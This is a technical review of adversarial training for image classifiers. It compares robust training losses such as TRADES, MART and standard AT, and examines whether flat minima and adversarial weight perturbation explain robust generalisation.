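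Training data can also matter more than network size. An 18-layer network trained on generated images is listed at 58.50%, compared with 57.14% for Gowal and colleagues' larger WRN-70-16, which was trained without extra data.

The most informative comparison on the leaderboard is between DM-AT and IKL on a WRN-28-10. They differ only in the loss and score 0.4 points apart on both CIFAR datasets. DM-AT's WRN-70-16 scores 3.4 points above its WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and 3.9 points above it on CIFAR-100. The gain from the larger network is therefore eight or nine times the gain from the new loss, though the larger network may also have had a larger training set.

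### The cost in clean accuracy

A loss can raise robust accuracy by giving up clean accuracy, so both need to be compared. *VanillaBench* measures how much clean accuracy adversarial training gives up overall. For 186 models on the leaderboard, it subtracts the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained network from that of the robust one. When the ordinary network is matched by architecture, the average difference is −7.6 points on CIFAR-10, −17.5 on CIFAR-100 and −8.5 on ImageNet.

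About half of the matches use a related architecture because no one had published a figure for the exact one. With only exact matches, the CIFAR-100 difference shrinks to −14.0 points (ten models), and the CIFAR-10 difference hardly changes. All the ImageNet matches were exact.

The study doesn't compare losses, but its reference for an ordinary WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, 96.0%, makes it possible to work out the cost for each row of Gowal and colleagues' matched comparison. The table gives the loss of clean accuracy in points:

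| Loss | CIFAR-10 only | With extra images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 11.15 | 5.07 |
| TRADES | 13.26 | 7.64 |
| MART | 15.49 | 5.55 |

The size of each drop in clean accuracy depends on the reference model. *RobustBench*'s own ordinary WRN-28-10 has only 94.78% clean accuracy, and using it as the reference would make every drop 1.2 points smaller. The differences between losses would stay the same. Compared with standard AT, TRADES has clean accuracy about two points lower without extra images and 2.6 points lower with them, and robust accuracy about one point higher in each case. The two-point difference is less certain, because clean accuracy varied between the ten standard AT runs with a standard deviation of 1.2 points.

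The extra images reduce the drop in clean accuracy by 5.6 to 9.9 points, more than switching between any of the three losses does. With 20 million generated images, DM-AT and IKL bring the drop down to 3.6 and 3.8 points on the same architecture. A model trained with a new loss may therefore have better clean accuracy than an older TRADES model only because it had more training data.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

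A fair comparison of losses would use the same code, architecture, activation function, images, augmentation and mix of original and generated data for each loss. It would also use weight averaging, label smoothing and adversarial weight perturbation either with every loss or with none.

Weight decay, the training budget and the weight on the penalty are harder to deal with. Fixing them at the values that suit TRADES would favour TRADES. It would be fairer to tune them separately for each loss on held-out images, with the same number of trial runs for each. Standard AT needs this tuning as much as the newer losses do, given what it gained from a slightly larger training budget.

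Losses also differ in how much computation they need. On CIFAR-10, ten-step BETA takes nine times as many gradient computations for the attack as standard AT. One could instead use that computation to train a larger network with standard AT, so a loss that needs more computation should also have to outperform that larger network.

Most of the losses trade clean accuracy for robustness, so one setting per loss isn't enough to compare them. Training each loss at several penalty weights, and standard AT at several perturbation budgets, would show whether a loss improves the trade-off or only reaches a different point on it.

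The evaluation should include AutoAttack and an attack aimed at the particular loss, such as those that exposed masking in GAIRAT and MART. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) repeats the standard caution that accuracy under AutoAttack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. If two losses score 52% and 51%, the true order could be the reverse. Checkpoint selection also needs a strong attack, because a weak one favours the losses that happen to resist it.

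Detecting small differences also requires repeated runs. If robust accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.23 points between runs, about six runs of each loss are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.4 points. One or two runs of each are enough to detect a one-point difference.

Repeating the training doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test images. Suppose that under attack, exactly one of two networks is right on 10% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The difference between their accuracies then has a standard error of about 0.3 points from the choice of images alone. A gain of 0.4 points on one dataset is therefore weak evidence, and results on several datasets are stronger evidence.

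Among the newer losses, PSAL has been tested in a way that comes fairly close to this standard. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues trained it with the same recipe as TRADES, with three runs of each loss and three datasets. The main weakness of the test is that they chose the checkpoints with PGD-40, the attack under which PSAL's lead was larger.

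## The case that flat minima explain robust generalisation

In the comparisons above, early stopping, weight averaging and a larger weight decay each improved standard AT at least as much as switching to TRADES did. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) proposes an explanation that could cover both such changes and the newer losses. On this view, they all lead to flat minima, where small changes to the weights don't increase the adversarial loss (the cross-entropy on attacked images) much. If so, some of the robustness of TRADES and MART may come from flatness rather than from the reasons their designers gave.

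### Flatness in the inputs and in the weights

In input space, flatness means the loss changes little when the image changes. Adversarial training aims for this directly. Other methods penalise the slope of the loss with respect to the image, its curvature, or its departure from linearity.

Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, use a penalty of the last kind:

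$$\big|\,\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^{\top}\nabla_x \ell(x)\,\big|$$

The penalised error is the difference between the actual loss at the attacked image and the loss predicted from the slope at the clean image. A loss that rises steeply in a straight line has no such error, so the penalty alone doesn't flatten the loss, but it does make the slope a reliable guide for a one-step attack. When Li and Yu trained with one-step attacks and no penalty, the error jumped when catastrophic overfitting began. With the penalty, one-step training reached 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 43.4% for standard AT with seven steps and 46.4% for TRADES. An epoch took 1.5 minutes, compared with 5.4 for standard AT and 13.2 for TRADES.

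Flatness in weight space means the loss changes little when the weights change. Measuring it for the adversarial loss requires rerunning the attack at every new set of weights. According to the 2020 paper, two earlier studies found no link between flatness and robustness, but they reused perturbations made for the original weights, which underestimates the loss.

Training and test images give slightly different loss curves, so the best weights for one set are slightly off for the other. The usual argument for flat minima is that this mismatch raises the test loss less when the curve is flat. For example, if the training loss for a single weight w is aw² and the test loss is the same curve shifted sideways by 0.1, training ends at w = 0, where the test loss is 0.01a. This is 0.01 for a flat curve with a = 1, but 1 for a sharp curve with a = 100.

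### Flatness and the robust generalisation gap

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* tests this argument in adversarial training by plotting the adversarial loss as a network's weights move in random directions. It scales each direction to the size of the weights and repeats the attack at every point.

A variant of ResNet-18, trained with standard AT on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, reached its highest robust accuracy on test images at epoch 103. Up to then, the loss around the weights was flat and the robust generalisation gap was small. Afterwards the loss grew sharper and the gap widened, until the network had 84% robust accuracy on training images and 43% on test images. The same trend appeared with two other architectures, two other datasets and other learning-rate schedules.

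They then compared standard AT with early-stopped AT, TRADES, MART and RST, which applies the TRADES loss to additional unlabelled images. All four alternatives had a flatter loss and a smaller robust generalisation gap than standard AT, and the methods with flatter losses had smaller gaps. Nobody had designed these methods to flatten the loss in weight space, so the researchers concluded that the methods do it implicitly.

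This comparison covers only five methods, and the researchers judged flatness by eye, which can be misleading. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) found that when they trained with very small batches or a different optimiser (Adam), standard AT became more robust, but the plotted loss looked less flat.

### How adversarial weight perturbation works

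Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) tries to flatten the loss deliberately. Write ρ(w) for the average adversarial loss at the weights w. AWP minimises the highest value of ρ near w:

$$\min_w \;\max_{v}\; \rho(w+v) \qquad \text{with } \|v_l\| \le \gamma\,\|w_l\| \text{ for every layer } l$$

The bound is relative because the scale of the weights is partly arbitrary. In a network with ReLU activations, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 doesn't change any output. A fixed bound would constrain these two equivalent networks differently. With γ = 0.005, a layer whose weights have norm 20 can move by at most 0.1.

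For each batch of images, standard AT with AWP runs as follows:

1. Attack the images with ten PGD steps at the current weights w.
2. Hold the attacked images fixed and take one gradient step on the weights that increases the average loss. Scale the step in each layer to the length of that layer's weights, and shorten it if it exceeds the bound. The result is v.
3. Compute the gradient of the average loss on the same attacked images at the shifted weights w + v.
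4. Return to w and take an ordinary descent step there, using the gradient from w + v.

The update is therefore w ← w − η∇ρ(w + v), where η is the learning rate. Each image gets its own perturbation in the first step, but the whole batch shares a single v.

A first-order approximation shows why this favours flat weights. If the step uses the full bound, then for small γ

$$\rho(w+v) \;\approx\; \rho(w) + \gamma\sum_l \|w_l\|\,\|\nabla_{w_l}\rho(w)\|$$

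The second term penalises the slope of the adversarial loss with respect to the weights. Near a sharp minimum, this slope grows quickly as the weights move away from the lowest point, and noisy training batches keep moving them.

AWP adds relatively little computation because adversarial training already requires so much. Ten attack steps and one weight update need eleven forward and backward passes, and AWP adds a twelfth. Measured training time rose by about 8%. Taking five or ten steps on the weights gave almost the same robustness as taking one.

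AWP raised the robust accuracy of standard AT, TRADES and MART, though by different amounts. In a test on ResNet-18, values of γ between 0.001 and 0.005 worked well. At γ = 0.02 the loss was flatter and the gap smaller than at any lower value, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images.

### The PAC-Bayes argument

The AWP study also gives a theoretical motivation, based on PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the test error of a network with randomly perturbed weights. Let u be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every weight, n the number of training images, and P a distribution over weights fixed before training. For this argument only, ρ is the robust error on the training images and R the robust error on new ones. With probability at least 1 − q,

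$$\mathbb{E}_u R(w+u) \;\le\; \rho(w) + \big\{\mathbb{E}_u\,\rho(w+u) - \rho(w)\big\} + 4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P)+\ln(2n/q)}{n}}$$

The term in braces measures flatness as the average rise in error when noise perturbs the weights. If σ is a fixed fraction of the length of the weight vector, the last term becomes a constant. The average rise can't exceed the worst rise, so the argument is that AWP controls the bound by reducing the worst rise.

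This bound does not fully match the method. It counts errors, whereas AWP trains with cross-entropy. It also applies to a network with noise added to its weights, but the network in use has no such noise. Finally, the bound requires only a small average rise in loss, while AWP reduces the worst-case rise, which is a much stricter target because the worst case can be far larger than the average. Random perturbations raised the adversarial loss noticeably only when they were as large as the weights themselves (γ = 1), while AWP's perturbations raised it sharply at γ = 0.005.

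The constant is also too large for the bound to be informative. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so noise about as long as AWP's perturbation at γ = 0.005 has a σ of about 1.5 millionths of the length of the weight vector. If P is a Gaussian centred on zero with the same σ, the last term exceeds 8,000 for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, while an error rate can't exceed 1. Getting that term below 1 would take noise about 40 times as long as the weight vector, which would destroy the network. The bound is a reason to try flattening the loss, but it doesn't predict that doing so will help.

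### Sharpness-aware minimisation and weight averaging

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a similar method from ordinary training. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, give its objective as

$$\min_w \max_{\|v\|\le\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_{w+v}(x),\,y\big)$$

SAM and AWP both compute the gradient at nearby weights where the loss is higher, then apply it to the original weights. But SAM uses clean images, so it flattens the clean loss. It also puts one fixed limit on the perturbation of the whole weight vector, while AWP limits each layer's perturbation relative to the size of that layer's weights. The extra pass roughly doubles the compute needed for ordinary training, but it adds proportionally less to adversarial training, which already uses extra passes to generate attacks.

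Weight averaging doesn't perturb anything. After each training step t, it updates a running average of the weights:

$$\bar w_t = \tau\,\bar w_{t-1} + (1-\tau)\,w_t$$

Training continues from w_t, and only the final predictions use the averaged weights. The idea is that gradient steps circle a minimum, so the average should lie closer to its centre. AWP and SAM, by contrast, change the path of training and can lead to a different minimum. Stutz and colleagues tried values of τ from 0.98 to 0.9975, which average over roughly the last 50 to 400 steps. With their batch size, 400 steps is about one epoch on CIFAR-10.

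### Measuring flatness

Stutz and colleagues replaced the visual comparison with two numbers. Average-case flatness is the average rise in the adversarial loss when the weights change at random:

$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ell\big(f_{w+v}(x+\delta),y\big)\Big] - \max_{\delta}\ell\big(f_{w}(x+\delta),y\big)$$

In each layer, the random change v may be up to half as long as the weights. Worst-case flatness uses the maximum over v instead of the average, and the search for the worst v runs jointly with the attack on the images. It limits v to a much smaller fraction of the weights' length. The main paper gives this fraction as 0.00075, but *Supplementary Material for Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) gives 0.003, which fits the published values better. For both measures, a lower value means a flatter loss.

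The relative limits matter because simpler measures depend on the scale of the weights. A common one is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. For the standard AT network it was 1,990. Doubling the weights of the convolutional layers reduced it to 505 and halving them raised it to 7,936, although the predictions stayed essentially the same.

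Stutz and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with many methods and normally ran the training to the end, without early stopping. They measured robust error with AutoAttack on 1,000 images. The table shows a selection:

| Training | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness | Robust error, training images | Robust error, test images | Test images, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
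| Standard AT | 1.21 | 6.48 | 10.7 | 62.8 | 54.6 |
| MART | 0.73 | 3.17 | 20.8 | 61.0 | 54.7 |
| TRADES | 0.57 | 2.25 | 15.8 | 56.7 | 53.4 |
| AT with AWP | 0.35 | 2.68 | 43.1 | 54.3 | 53.6 |
| AT with Entropy-SGD | 0.28 | 1.80 | 46.1 | 58.6 | 56.9 |
| AT with AutoAugment | 0.49 | 0.69 | 47.9 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| AT with label smoothing | 0.65 | 2.72 | 8.0 | 61.2 | 54.0 |
| AT with weight averaging | 1.28 | 5.98 | 10.0 | 60.0 | 53.0 |
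| AT with SiLU | 1.71 | 4.20 | 5.6 | 60.0 | 53.7 |

Entropy-SGD is an optimiser that favours minima with a low loss throughout their neighbourhood. The flatness values in the table are for networks trained without early stopping.

Across all the networks, adversarial loss on test images had a correlation of 0.85 with average-case flatness and 0.54 with worst-case flatness. The lower worst-case correlation somewhat weakens the rationale for AWP, which trains against the worst nearby weights. AWP did improve worst-case flatness over standard AT, but TRADES, which doesn't target flatness, improved it slightly more. Worst-case flatness is also noisy. When Stutz and colleagues retrained their standard AT network, the measured value fell from 6.49 to 5.1.

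Flatness of the clean loss is a poor predictor of robustness. The average-case measure of this flatness had a correlation of only 0.27 with the adversarial loss, so minimising SAM's objective doesn't necessarily produce the kind of flatness associated with robustness.

### Does flatness cause robustness?

The strongest evidence for a causal link is that AWP is designed to flatten the loss and makes networks more robust. But AWP also makes the network fit the training images less closely, raising robust error on them from 10.7% to 43.1% in the table. AutoAugment, which doesn't perturb the weights, has a similar effect on training error and about the same test error as AWP. Both results could come from weaker fitting, with flatness as a by-product.

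A flatter network isn't always more robust. In the AWP study, early-stopped AT had the flattest loss of the five methods and the smallest gap between robust accuracy on training and test images, but not the highest robust accuracy on test images. Its robust accuracy on training images was about 60%, some 20 points below the level at the end of training. A small gap isn't enough, since even a useless network that always gives the same answer has no gap and a perfectly flat error rate. The study therefore claims only that flatness narrows the gap, and that this helps if the network also fits the attacked training images well.

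Training with random weight perturbations as large in norm as the weights gave about the same flatness as AWP with γ = 0.005, but the network was less robust than with standard AT. According to the study, this is because such large perturbations make the network hard to train.

The table also contains exceptions. SiLU activations had worse average-case flatness than the standard AT baseline but a lower robust error, 60.0% against 62.8%. Weight averaging reached the same error as SiLU without improving average-case flatness. Entropy-SGD had the best average-case flatness in the table, but AWP, AutoAugment and TRADES had lower robust errors. These exceptions are not conclusive, because SiLU and weight averaging both had better worst-case flatness than the baseline, and with 1,000 test images a difference of 2.8 points could partly be chance.

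Early stopping limits what flatness can explain about the losses. Without early stopping, the robust errors in the table range from 54.0% to 62.8%. With it, all the methods except Entropy-SGD fall between 53.0% and 54.7%, too close together to rank using 1,000 images. The correlation therefore seems to reflect mainly how badly each method overfits by the end of training. In matched comparisons, the newer losses improved on TRADES after early stopping, and these data can't show whether flatness explains those gains.

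The correlation of 0.85 is also with the adversarial loss, not the robust error. Stutz and colleagues note that a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean a lower error when the loss is above 2.3, the loss from guessing among ten classes. In that range, a network can lower its loss by becoming less confident in its wrong answers, without correcting them. Label smoothing nearly halves the average-case flatness measure relative to standard AT, but lowers the robust error by only 1.6 points.

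Confidence alone could produce part of the correlation. Suppose there are two classes and the true one leads by 2 on an attacked image, which gives a loss of 0.13. A change in the weights shifts this lead by +3 or −3 with equal probability, so the average loss rises to 0.66, an increase of 0.53. Doubling the weights and biases of the final layer raises the lead to 4. It also doubles the shifts to ±6, because the allowed change in the weights is proportional to their size. The average loss then rises from 0.02 to 1.06, an increase of 1.05. By this measure the network is half as flat as before, although it predicts the same class for every image.

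Stutz and colleagues' scaling test doesn't reveal this problem because they scaled only convolutional layers followed by batch normalisation, which cancels the change. TRADES and label smoothing make a network less confident, so some of its apparent flatness may come from smaller scores.

### When flat networks are not robust

A stronger claim than AWP's is that flat minima protect a network against changes to its inputs even without adversarial training. In a linear model with one output, w·(x + δ) = (w + Δ)·x for a suitable Δ, so changing the input has the same effect as some change to the weights. A loss that is flat in the weights should therefore be flat in the inputs too.

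Yoo and Yoon extend this reasoning to deep networks. For every small change to an image, they derive a change to the weights that gives the same output. The size of the weight change depends on how sensitive the network is to its inputs compared with its weights. They argue from this that data augmentation makes networks more robust when it covers the immediate surroundings of each image, because such augmentation leads to flatter minima.

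However, the matching change to the weights can differ from one image to the next. Flatness measures usually apply one weight change to all the images and average the results. The average can stay low even if every change causes a large loss on a few images, while the attacker can choose the worst change for each image separately.

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, conclude that flatness gives local robustness but nothing beyond that. They measure sharpness, the opposite of flatness, in the network's final layer. For a single image it is

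$$\kappa = \|w\|^2\,\|\phi\|^2 \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$$

where w holds the final layer's weights, φ is the input to that layer, and p_j is the predicted probability of class j. The sum depends only on the predicted probabilities. In the three-class example, it is 0.46 for the clean prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and 0.58 for the attacked prediction (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), which is wrong. If the attack continues until the prediction is (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), the sum drops to 0.04. The confident mistake is therefore in a much flatter place than the correct answer.

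Walter and colleagues ran a ten-step PGD attack on a ResNet-18 trained without attacks. Sharpness rose to a peak near the decision boundary and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept growing. They call the flat region beyond the boundary the "Uncanny Valley". So flatness at an attacked image doesn't show that the prediction is correct.

In another experiment, they multiplied the final layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50 after training. Larger factors made the network flatter by their measure, and the loss stayed almost constant along more of the attack's path before rising suddenly. But this scaling doesn't move the decision boundary, so an attack that fools one version of the network also fools the others.

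Confidence affects this measure and Stutz and colleagues' average-case flatness in opposite ways. In the two-class example above, doubling the final layer reduces κ by about a third but doubles the average rise in loss. κ measures curvature at a single point, and a confident prediction is far from the boundary where the loss bends. Stutz and colleagues' perturbations are large enough to cross that boundary. Saying that one network is flatter than another therefore means little unless the measure is specified.

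Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, disputes the part of Walter and colleagues' conclusion that guarantees local robustness. The proof of that guarantee bounds how much the loss can rise when an image changes slightly, but omits the slope of the loss on the grounds that it is zero at a minimum. But training minimises the average loss over all images, so the slopes for individual images can cancel in the average without being zero.

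Opazo's counterexample has three training points with the same input, x = 1. Two have label 1 and one has label 0, so the best model gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. For a point with label 1, moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss by 0.0023, more than 210 times what the published bound allows. The slope that the bound omits also matters in trained networks. Opazo perturbed the final layer's inputs in five CIFAR-10 networks, each on 2,048 images. For perturbations of up to 0.3% of the length of those inputs, the loss always rose by more than the curvature term alone would allow.

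A second objection is that κ can change when the network's behaviour doesn't. Adding the same vector to every class's weights in the final layer shifts all the scores by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it can make κ arbitrarily large. Subtracting the average of the class weights before computing κ removes this ambiguity. Opazo also derives a corrected bound that keeps the slope. This bound applies to changes in the final layer's input, and extending it to changes in the image requires a separate limit on how much the earlier layers can amplify those changes.

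These objections don't affect the finding that attacks can end in flat regions, which follows from the shape of the cross-entropy when a network is confidently wrong. But Walter and colleagues ran their main experiments on ordinarily trained networks. Adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident, so the flat region beyond their decision boundary may be less pronounced.

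## Do flatness regularisers help every loss?

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) requires only a loss's gradient, so researchers can add it to almost any of the losses above. Success with one loss doesn't show how well it works with another, where it may raise robust accuracy by a different amount or only at a different setting. Unless the gain is the same for every loss, which of two losses is better may depend on the regulariser used with them.

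### AWP's gain on five methods

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* gives AutoAttack results for three losses used to train networks on CIFAR-10 alone and for two methods that use additional images. The pre-training method takes a network already trained on other images and fine-tunes it for 50 epochs. RST is TRADES with additional images. The first three rows below use a WRN-34-10 and the last two a WRN-28-10. All the AWP runs limit the weight perturbation to γ = 0.005.

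| Method | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with AWP | Gain | Gain under PGD-20 | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 52.60 | 54.04 | +1.44 | +2.04 | −0.50 |
| TRADES | 53.08 | 56.17 | +3.09 | +2.94 | +0.71 |
| MART | 51.10 | 54.23 | +3.13 | +2.12 | +0.26 |
| Pre-training | 54.92 | 57.39 | +2.47 | +4.03 | +0.44 |
| RST | 59.53 | 60.05 | +0.52 | +1.13 | −1.44 |

AWP raised robust accuracy in every row, but the gains ranged from half a percentage point to three points. Under AutoAttack, TRADES and MART gained about twice as much as standard AT. The ranking of these gains also depends on the attack, since pre-training gained the most under PGD-20.

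MART remains weak against attacks other than PGD on the cross-entropy even when trained with AWP. Its accuracy is 7.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20 without AWP, and 6.5 points lower with AWP. For TRADES with AWP, the drop is 3.1 points. MART with AWP beats TRADES with AWP by 1.4 points under PGD-20 but loses to it by 1.9 points under AutoAttack.

For standard AT, the AWP researchers also tested other datasets, using ResNet-18 and PGD-20. "Best" is the most robust checkpoint and "last" is the end of training:

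| Dataset | Best, AT | Best, with AWP | Last, AT | Last, with AWP | Change in clean accuracy (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.36 | 59.12 | 44.49 | 55.87 | +1.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.79 | 55.39 | 44.44 | 54.73 | −3.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.22 | 30.71 | 20.82 | 30.28 | −2.14 |

AWP's gain is 9 to 11 points at the end of training but only 3 to 6 at the best checkpoint, so much of it comes from preventing robust overfitting, which early stopping also does. When perturbations were limited by Euclidean length instead, AWP added 3.5 to 5.7 points at the best checkpoint and raised clean accuracy on all three datasets.

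PGD-20 probably overstates the gain from AWP on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack, AWP improved Stutz and colleagues' early-stopped ResNet-18 by one point, though they used only 1,000 test images. Together with the WRN-34-10 result, this suggests that AWP adds 1 to 1.5 points to standard AT with early stopping.

### Are the baselines comparable?

The AWP paper describes the training settings for its baselines, but says that its AutoAttack comparison uses leaderboard results. A footnote explains that the paper's figure for standard AT is for a WRN-34-10, whereas the leaderboard's model is a WRN-34-20. This suggests that standard AT is the only AutoAttack baseline that isn't from the leaderboard. The TRADES and RST figures also match their RobustBench entries to two decimals.

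The published TRADES model on the leaderboard is a poor baseline for measuring AWP's effect because it used a weight decay of 0.0002, while the AWP study used 0.0005. Pang and colleagues found that this change alone raised standard AT's accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.5 points. In principle, it could account for all of AWP's apparent gain on TRADES.

That seems unlikely. The AWP study's TRADES row has 56.33% accuracy under PGD-20, about the same as the published model. Its clean accuracy differs slightly, so the row probably comes from a new run, in which case the larger weight decay did not make TRADES more robust. Yang and colleagues' own TRADES run, without weight averaging, reached 53.16% under AutoAttack, which is also close to the leaderboard figure.

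Jin, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion*, also list TRADES with and without AWP. The accuracies are under AutoAttack:

| Dataset and network | TRADES | TRADES with AWP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 53.0 | 56.2 | +3.2 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 44.3 | 46.3 | +2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 46.4 | 47.7 | +1.3 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 26.9 | 28.6 | +1.7 |

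The first row may not be an independent check, because its TRADES baseline has the same clean accuracy (84.65%) as the one in the AWP study. In the other rows, AWP's gain on a single loss varies more than twofold between networks and datasets, so the three-point gain on TRADES is specific to a large network on CIFAR-10.

The RST gain is the least certain of the five. If the baseline is a single published model, a half-point gain is hard to distinguish from chance, since the AWP paper reports only that standard deviations between runs were below 0.40 points. The 1.1-point gain under PGD-20 is somewhat better evidence that AWP still helps RST.

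### Does AWP change the ranking?

AWP hardly changes the order of the five methods. RST stays first, followed by pre-training and TRADES. MART moves from last place to fourth, only 0.19 points ahead of standard AT.

The gaps between the methods change more. TRADES leads standard AT by 0.5 points without AWP and by 2.1 points with it. RST's lead over TRADES shrinks from 6.5 points to 3.9 with AWP. TRADES with AWP, which uses no extra images, beats pre-training without AWP by more than a point.

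The growing lead of TRADES is evidence against the claim that it is more robust than standard AT only because it leads to flatter minima. If that were true, flattening the minima of both methods directly should narrow the gap. Instead the gap widens, and it also widens under PGD-20, from 0.2 points to 1.1. Some other property of the TRADES loss must contribute, at least when both methods use AWP. Tuning γ separately for each loss on this network would have made the comparison stronger.

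### Which loss does the weight perturbation raise?

Changing the loss also changes what AWP flattens. In standard AT, the weight perturbation v raises the cross-entropy on the attacked images. In TRADES, the attack first maximises the KL divergence, and then v raises the whole TRADES loss, including the cross-entropy on clean images. The same happens in RST, where the loss also includes the extra images.

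The description for MART is less explicit. The attack uses cross-entropy and the final weight update uses the MART loss, but for v the description refers back to the general formula, where the loss could be either. The AWP paper introduces all these versions as differing only in the method's own loss, so v presumably raises the MART loss too.

These losses can respond very differently to the same change in the weights. In the three-class example, the clean prediction is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the attacked one is (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The table shows three possible effects of a small weight change, with the attacked image held fixed as in AWP and β = 6:

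| New clean prediction | New attacked prediction | Change in AT loss | Change in TRADES loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 0 | +0.98 |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | +0.29 | +0.99 |
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | +0.29 | −0.36 |

In the first row, the network becomes more confident on the clean image and no worse on the attacked one. The AT loss is flat in this direction, but the TRADES loss rises steeply because the two predictions have moved apart. In the last row, both predictions get worse, so the AT loss rises, but the TRADES loss falls because the predictions are closer together. A minimum that is flat for one loss can therefore be sharp for the other.

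The evidence on flatness is harder to interpret for TRADES. The AWP paper plots cross-entropy on adversarial examples for every method, so for TRADES it measures the flatness of a different loss from the one that training flattened.

It might also explain why TRADES gains more from AWP than standard AT does. With TRADES, v protects both the clean prediction and its agreement with the attacked prediction, whereas with standard AT it protects only the attacked prediction. The clean accuracy results partly fit this explanation, since AWP raised clean accuracy for TRADES and lowered it for standard AT. But AWP lowered it even more for RST, which also uses the TRADES loss. A direct test would be to train with TRADES but choose v to raise only the cross-entropy on attacked images.

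### Does the same perturbation size work?

"Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization" (AWP) varied γ for standard AT and TRADES on ResNet-18. Models trained with either loss became clearly more robust for γ between 0.001 and 0.005, although the best value differed between the two. A designer could therefore start from a value that works for one loss and expect some gain with the other, but would need to tune γ for the full gain.

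The overlap may be partly because the size of AWP's step depends on the norm of the weights, not the size of the gradient. Multiplying a loss by ten therefore leaves v unchanged, and the TRADES loss does not need a smaller γ just because its values are larger. The damage done by a perturbation of a given size still depends on the loss.

The main results for MART, pre-training and RST use only γ = 0.005, so RST's small gain could partly reflect a poor choice of γ. The best setting isn't entirely clear even for standard AT, because the paper reports the same robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 55.39%, with γ = 0.01 in one experiment and γ = 0.005 in another.

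### Random weights and a Taylor expansion

AWP looks for the worst nearby weights. Jin and colleagues instead want the TRADES penalty to stay small when random noise changes the weights. Let u be Gaussian noise added to every weight, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Training on many noisy copies of a network would be expensive, so they approximate the noisy network's output with a Taylor expansion:

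$$f_{w+u}(x) \;\approx\; f_w(x) + J(x)u + \tfrac12\, u^{\top}H(x)u$$

Here J(x) is the slope of the output with respect to the weights and H(x) is its curvature. The learner then compares the clean and attacked images on each part of the expansion:

$$\ell(f_w(x),y) + \beta L\big(f_w(x),f_w(x')\big) + \eta\, \mathbb{E}_u L\big(J(x)u,\,J(x')u\big) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_u L\big(u^{\top}H(x)u,\,u^{\top}H(x')u\big)$$

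where x′ is the attacked image and L is a cross-entropy between two normalised outputs. The first two terms are essentially TRADES, with β = 6. The other two encourage the outputs for the clean and attacked images to respond to weight noise in the same way. For each batch, the attack uses one random draw of u and increases the disagreement between the two predictions at the weights w + u.

Jin and colleagues replace the disagreement between the full outputs with the sum of the disagreements between their parts, and claim that this sum is an upper bound by convexity. But convexity only gives such a bound for averages, not sums. For example, squared distance is convex, but if the outputs differ by 1 in each of two parts, the full outputs differ by 2, so their squared distance is 4, while the squared distances for the parts add up to only 2. The extra terms are better understood as a heuristic,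 and Jin and colleagues list this step among their approximations.

The method also differs from AWP in what it flattens, which is mainly the disagreement between the predictions on the clean and attacked images. If a small weight change lowers the true class's score by the same amount on both images, the difference measured by the extra terms is zero, even though the attacked image may now be misclassified. The noise also doesn't affect the clean cross-entropy term.

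The table shows accuracy for a WRN-34-10. The clean column compares the baseline with the version that has both extra terms:

| Dataset | Baseline | Clean | AutoAttack, baseline | With first-order term | With both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 84.65 → 85.98 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 54.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES with AWP | 85.17 → 86.12 | 56.2 | 57.1 | 57.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 60.22 → 62.93 | 26.9 | 28.1 | 27.9 |
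| CIFAR-100 | TRADES with AWP | 60.38 → 64.71 | 28.6 | 29.8 | 30.2 |

The Taylor terms raise robust accuracy by 1.0 to 1.6 points and clean accuracy by 1.0 to 4.3 points. Nearly all of the robustness gain comes from the first-order term. On CIFAR-10, the robustness gain is 1.2 points both with and without AWP, so the Taylor terms and AWP seem to improve robustness in different ways.

This result is somewhat surprising because, in the AWP study, random weight perturbations had little effect on standard AT when their norm was up to 30% of the weights' norm, and they reduced robustness from 60% upwards. The Taylor method may succeed because η directly sets the strength of the extra terms, so they can matter even when the noise is small. Its different loss may also explain the result, and neither study separates the two explanations.

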